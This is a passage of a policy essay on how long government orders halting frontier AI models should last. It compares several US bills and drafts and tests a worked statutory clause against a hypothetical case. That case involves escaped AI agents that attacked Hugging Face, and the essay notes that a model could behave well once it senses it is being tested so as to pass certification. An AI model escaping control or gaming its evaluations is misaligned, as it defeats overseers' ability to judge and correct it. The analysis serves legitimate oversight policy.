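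The bill could also be read the opposite way, as letting the company restart the system right after shutting it down. It requires the company to carry out the order and confirm that it has done so, but doesn't forbid turning the system back on. A developer could therefore claim that it complied the moment the system shut down. Few would take that risk, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Still, a statute that could support either a permanent ban or a brief interruption gives very little guidance to the people who have to obey it. The Secretary could solve the problem in a particular case by writing an end date into the order, but the bill doesn't require one.

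The two bills could also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that authorized a halt for imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentioned Section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to argue that an order based on a past incident rests on a ground other than imminent catastrophic risk.

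### Anthropic's draft and the 45-day court order

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

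An order would last 45 days under the bill described in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). In the six-month case, an order issued on day 0 would end on day 45, when the investigators reported and 60 days before the developer finished its fix. The department would need three extensions to reach day 180 and eight to reach a full year. If the court could not extend the order, the developer could restart the unrepaired model just as the government learned what was wrong with it.

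The assumption that an order would come on day 0 is optimistic, because the department would first have to prepare a detailed case and persuade a judge. The model could keep running in the meantime. The SEC made the same complaint about injunctions in *Sloan*.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

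Anthropic's draft would limit a halt to 45 days even after the government had proved its case to a judge. The FRONTIER Act sets the same limit for an order based on only a preliminary suspicion, and an order under that act can last 90 days once the developer has had the chance of a hearing. The draft's limit is also shorter than the routine wait of 60 to 90 days between models that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed.

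### The Senate negotiators' draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on its terms. The bill would require AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

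The reported terms include no time limit. The power they describe is over releases, so it would not stop the training and internal use in the six-month case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, which a ban on release would not have stopped.

The senators might see less need for a time limit on blocking a release than on a halt, because each day of a halt harms customers who already depend on the model, and an unreleased model has no customers. But a developer can lose its lead while its release is blocked, and without a time limit the block would last until the government or a court acted.

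The table compares the proposals, assuming that the first order takes effect on day 0.

| Proposal | Who orders the halt | First order | To reach day 180 | To reach day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days | Final order and one renewal | Final order and three renewals |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | No end date | Nothing further | Nothing further |
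| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | 45 days | Three extensions, if the court can grant them | Eight extensions, if the court can grant them |
| Senate draft, as reported | Federal government | No limit reported; covers releases only | Not settled | Not settled |

### Arguments for longer and shorter limits

Safety advocates have mostly argued about who should decide and how much the government should have to prove. Calvin said that Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry" and that it would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to block a frontier model. Hashim adds that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. These objections also support longer halts. If the department has to prove its case again every 45 days to a judge who gives its experts no deference, it will spend much of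 each period preparing for the next hearing.

Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic of the draft, argued that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least be able to "evolve in time." Her complaint was about rules for evaluators and safety standards, but it also applies to time limits. Nobody has yet carried out a halt under a statute like these, so the first limits will be guesses. A bad guess is easier to correct under the FRONTIER Act than under the others, because the Secretary can renew an order that proves too short and must lift one that proves too long.

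Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments." Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended its draft bill as a translation of that proposal into legislative language. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wants in law, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Cimino also said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

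Anthropic's critics understate the case for a strict limit. Hashim himself describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch," and after the June order it has good reason to want a judge and a deadline. But a judge who hears both sides already protects the company from an unfounded order. A 45-day limit adds little protection and could end a justified halt before anyone had repaired the model.

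Opponents of regulation reject the whole approach. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that AI companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its "edge to China." A six-month halt on one model is much narrower than a moratorium, but Johnson's concern still has some force, since Chinese developers are only months behind. It supports halting only the dangerous activity and lifting the order promptly. It less clearly supports a short time limit, which would let a dangerous model restart along with a safe one.

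President Donald Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. If he is right about that power, officials could still halt developers without the bills, using laws such as the export controls of June 2026, which had no time limit, no hearing and no duty to rescind. A company that fears long halts might therefore do better under the FRONTIER Act than with no new law.

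Trahan told an audience in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it." The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions for secrets and security. It doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, although congressional committees must receive a copy within three days. The public might therefore not learn the official reasons for a halt until its second month.

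### Where the bills stand

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Trahan and four other members as cosponsors, and the House referred it to two committees that day. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no later action. That month, Lieu was still urging colleagues to support the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support.

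Semafor called the Senate negotiators' bill the only viable option before 2027. But by late October, Newsquawk (2026) had relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. Anthropic's own draft is a company proposal, so a member of Congress would have to introduce it.

Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, which would at least give them a chance to correct the text.

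## A worked clause for a halt that may last months

The clause below is one defensible way to write a time limit for an AI halt. It divides the work between the Director, who runs the office that investigates AI incidents, and the Secretary, who heads the department that contains it. All periods are in calendar days. A full statute would define the danger, set penalties and provide for appeals in other sections.

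### The clause, part by part

> (a) Provisional order. The Director may order a developer to stop or restrict the training, internal use or deployment of an AI model if the Director has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity presents an imminent danger of serious harm to the public. The order must state the facts on which it is based. It also covers any model made from the named model, under any name. It expires 60 days after the developer receives it.

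The fixed length prevents an official from keeping a model shut down indefinitely on an untested suspicion. Investigators who report on day 45 would have 15 days to spare, compared with none under the FRONTIER Act. But a developer whose model was safe all along could lose two months. A detailed statement of the facts in the order could also show other people how to exploit the fault, so the agency would need permission to keep some details confidential.

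> (b) Final order. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary may issue a final order if, after hearing the developer, the Secretary finds in writing that the evidence shows that the danger is real. The final order replaces the provisional order when the developer receives it, and expires 120 days later.

The agency has to prove more before a halt can last for months. The provisional order stays in force until the developer receives the final one, so there is no unrestricted weekend between them. The FRONTIER Act's hearing rules would fit well here. The U.S. House text requires the Secretary to give the developer all the information behind the provisional order and to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

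The final order lasts 120 days because a 90-day order issued on day 75 would expire on day 165, while the Secretary was still studying the test results. The drawback is that four months can pass before the agency has to justify the halt again. The Secretary also supervises the Director, so the hearing is less independent than one before a judge.

> (c) Renewal. The Secretary may extend a final order on the same circumstances, for up to 90 days at a time, after hearing the developer and finding in writing that the danger still exists. The Secretary must state in the finding what the agency has learned and done since the last order, and why any older evidence is still accurate.

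The words "on the same circumstances" give the agency the clear authority that the SEC lacked in *Sloan*. The required statement makes it harder to copy an old finding and change the date. But writing it takes investigators away from their work, and if the developer is hiding records, the statement may reveal where the investigators are looking.

> (d) Same circumstances. The Director may not issue another provisional order against the same model on the same circumstances. Circumstances are new only if the Director shows that they consist of an event or defect that (1) the agency did not know about when it last issued or extended an order against the model, and (2) would justify an order even if the facts stated in earlier orders had never occurred. Learning more about the cause, extent or effects of a known event or defect does not make it new.

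Without this definition, the agency could go back to day 0 whenever investigators learned something. The words "last issued or extended" also stop the agency from holding back a second danger it already knows about and using it to start a new period when time on the first runs out. The drawback is that if a known danger turns out to be far worse than it looked, the agency gets no new period and can only use its remaining extensions.

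> (e) Outer limit. All federal orders that restrict a model based on the same circumstances, under this or any other law, may last no more than 300 days in total. Only Congress, by law, or a federal district court may allow more. If the Director proves that the danger continues, the court may allow up to 90 more days at a time, or restore for up to 90 days an order that expired early. A day does not count toward the limit if the court finds that the developer unlawfully withheld information on that day.

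A limit of 300 days covers the long estimate of 285, in which the first fix fails its test. Counting orders under other laws toward the limit keeps officials from switching to export controls on day 301. The obvious danger is that the limit expires before there is a working fix, and the judge is not persuaded to let the halt continue.

The clause includes a court because Congress might not act in time. A law enacted on April 18, 2026, extended a set of foreign surveillance powers only through April 30, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 8322* (2026). The Congressional Record shows that on June 10 the House was debating another short extension, from June 12 to July 2. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

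> (f) Rescission. A final order must state the repair the developer must make, the test the repaired model must pass, who will run the test and when the result is due. If the named tester is unavailable, the agency must run the test. The Secretary may add a condition only because of evidence that the agency did not have before. Within 30 days after the tester certifies that the developer has met the conditions, the Secretary must lift the order or show in writing that the certificate is wrong. If the Secretary does neither, the order ends. The Secretary must lift any order at once on finding that the danger has ended.

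These rescission conditions specify what the developer must do and make it hard for the agency to keep adding requirements. If the Secretary fails to answer, the order ends only for a model that has passed its test. But they also give the tester a great deal of power. A model that behaved well in response to signs that it was being tested could earn a certificate, and the Secretary would have 30 days to show what was wrong with it.

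> (g) Pending applications. If the Director applies for a final order or an extension at least 14 days before the current order expires, and the Secretary hears the developer before it expires, the current order continues until the Secretary decides, but for no more than 21 days. Those days count toward the outer limit. An expired order has no effect unless the court restores it under subsection (e).

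Section 303 of the Clean Air Act has a similar rule for emergency pollution orders, which last up to 60 days. If the Environmental Protection Agency sues the polluter within that time, the order continues for 14 more days, or longer if the court allows it. The worked clause uses 21 days because 14 would be one day too short in the six-month case.

The rule keeps the model off while a timely application is pending, so the developer has to accept that a 60-day provisional order may last 81 days. The 81-day ceiling matters because agencies have prolonged their use of this kind of interim power before. In *Sloan*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1961 treatise by Louis Loss, an authority on securities law, who had observed the SEC using its ten-day power to keep stocks suspended until delisting proceedings ended.

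### The six-month case, day by day

Applied to the case of the escaped agents, the clause would work as follows.

| Day | What happens | Order in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must preserve its records | Provisional, to day 60 |
| 45 | Investigators report, and the Director applies for a final order, one day before the deadline | Provisional |
| 58 | The Secretary hears the developer | Provisional |
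| 60 | The provisional order reaches its expiry date, but continues under (g) | Provisional, to day 81 at the latest |
| 75 | The Secretary issues the final order, with conditions for the repair and the test | Final, to day 195 |
| 105 | The developer finishes the fix, and testing begins | Final |
| 150 | The tester certifies that the model has passed | Final |
| 180 | The Secretary lifts the order, or it ends automatically | None |

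If the model fails the test on day 150, the Director has until day 181 to apply for an extension. A 90-day extension from day 195 would end on day 285. Under the long estimate, the decision on the second fix would come that same day, leaving only 15 days for any further delay before the outer limit.

### Five events that test it

*The agency repeats its old reasons.* Suppose the tester has no results by day 181. The Director applies for an extension and submits the finding from day 75 with a new date. That finding describes the model before its repair and omits what the agency has done since, so it does not meet subsection (c). The Secretary should refuse the extension. If the Secretary signs it anyway, a court could set it aside.

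A more careful Director would write that the tests are unfinished, that the agency has pressed the tester for a date, and that nobody has yet shown that the repair works. That would probably be enough for one extension, and perhaps it should be. It is harder to say when the same explanation stops being enough. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the *Sloan* argument, a Justice asked Harvey Pitt whether a court that found no abuse of discretion after the second ten-day order could reach a different conclusion after 18 more. Under subsection (c), a judge could at least compare what the agency did during each period. But the clause sets no minimum amount of progress, and an extension stays in force while the judge considers it.

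*A second, unrelated danger appears on day 40.* Investigators discover that the public version of the model, which the provisional order left running, gives users practical help with making a biological weapon. This would justify an order even if no agent had escaped, so the Director can issue a new provisional order against deployment. The new order has its own 60-day term, hearing and outer limit.

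The Director has to act before the Secretary issues the final order on day 75, because after that the agency will have known about the defect when it last issued an order. This prevents the agency from stockpiling defects, but it could put an agency that waits for proof at a disadvantage. An investigator might have a vague suspicion on day 70 and proof on day 80, and the developer would argue that the agency "knew" on day 70. The two limits also run separately, so orders against one model could last until day 340 without help from Congress or a court.

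*The agency misses its deadline while the danger continues.* The Director applies for a final order on day 50, four days late. The provisional order will therefore end on day 60 unless the Secretary hears the developer and issues a final order by then. Otherwise, the developer can lawfully restart the unrepaired model on day 61, and subsection (d) prevents the Director from issuing another provisional order over the escape.

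The Director would have to ask the court to restore the order. Even if a judge quickly issued a temporary restraining order, the model could run for a day or more, perhaps long enough for an attack. This is the clause's most dangerous failure, and an overworked office makes it more likely. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, lists some of the work that bill would give one new office. Its staff would license outside evaluators, review incident reports, reconsider which models the law covers, and advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

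A grace period would help with an honest mistake, but officials would soon treat its end as the real deadline. A better rule would require the Director to set a hearing date when issuing the provisional order, so that someone notices early if the application is late. States could also go to court themselves, since the clause limits only federal orders. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

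*The developer fixes the fault on day 60.* If the tester starts at once and needs the usual 45 days, it can certify the repair on day 105. The order must then end by day 135, which is 45 days earlier than in the main example, unless the Secretary shows that the certificate is wrong. However, the Secretary does not state the test conditions until day 75. A tester who waited for them would finish on day 120, and the order might last until day 150. The agency could avoid this delay by publishing a draft of the conditions with the investigators' report.

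On day 75 the Secretary would also have to decide whether an untested repair ends the danger, a question the FRONTIER Act leaves open too. A drafter who thinks an untested repair does not end the danger should add that such a repair is not by itself proof that the danger has ended.

A narrower order might satisfy both the Secretary and the developer. The U.S. House bill would let the Secretary define a restriction by whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place. The developer could then test the repaired model offline while the rest of the halt continued.

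*The developer restarts under a new model name.* Subsection (a) covers the renamed model, so the restart violates the order. It would also cover a fine-tuned version (one trained further on new material). It is less clear whether "made from" covers a separate model trained on the halted model's outputs. The FRONTIER Act has better wording, since it covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the outputs, weights or internal representations of the halted one. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly helps to evade the order. An illustrative clause can leave out this language to stay short, but a real one should copy it.

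Neither version covers a model that the developer trains independently with the same data and methods, even if the new model has the same fault. The Director would need a new provisional order, which subsection (d) allows because that subsection applies only to the same model. The developer could then face another 300 days for a fault the agency already understood. If the developer kept the new model internal, the Director might not learn of it until something else went wrong.

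### Where reasonable drafters differ

Congress once lengthened the time limit on a first order. In 1977, it let the Environmental Protection Agency issue emergency air-pollution orders without going to court, but they expired after 24 hours unless the agency sued, according to the earlier text in the U.S. Code. George Washington University's *Part 1*, a history of the section, notes that Congress amended it in 1990, and the limit is now 60 days.

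A drafter worried about mistakes might prefer a 30-day provisional order for an AI halt, since the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. But the rest of this clause would then require a hearing by day 30, two weeks before the investigators report, and a decision from the Secretary by day 51.

The argument for a shorter period is that officials may use all the time they have. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that each of the last three orders for the Campbell coal plant lasts exactly 90 days. Under the same law, the department issued a 30-hour order in June at Duke Energy's request and a four-day order in October at the request of the grid operator PJM. These were different kinds of emergency, so the comparison proves little about the officials' motives, but it does suggest that a drafter should choose the maximum as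 if it will be the usual length. A right to an early hearing, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would make 60 days easier to defend.

Drafters also disagree about who should grant extensions. The Secretary can act fastest and has the technical staff, but has publicly called the model dangerous. A judge is more independent but needs time to understand the evidence, and the Director's staff would have to prepare another court case instead of supervising the repair. Other parts of the government could also be involved. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. An older law on emergency fuel use, in the U.S. Code, lets the President extend a 90-day order by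 issuing another and sending it to Congress. Consultation and notice may expose a weak case, but neither gives the developer an independent decision. The clause lets the Secretary grant extensions for the first 300 days and requires a judge to grant them after that. This is sensible only if the developer can also challenge each extension in court.

The hardest choice is whether to set an outer limit at all. The FRONTIER Act has none, and its supporters can fairly argue that a dangerous model does not become safe just because 300 days have passed. Some faults may have no known repair, and a limit would then reward a developer for waiting.

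The Energy Department's recent record is a strong reason to keep an outer limit. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the first Campbell order on September 11, 2026. Between then and September 25, the department issued new 90-day orders for four other power plants, each taking effect the day after the previous order expired, according to the department's list. Each order required a new finding, but the department continued anyway. With an outer limit that a court can lift, a halt can still last as long as the danger does, but from day 301 the government has to prove its case to a judge to keep the model off.
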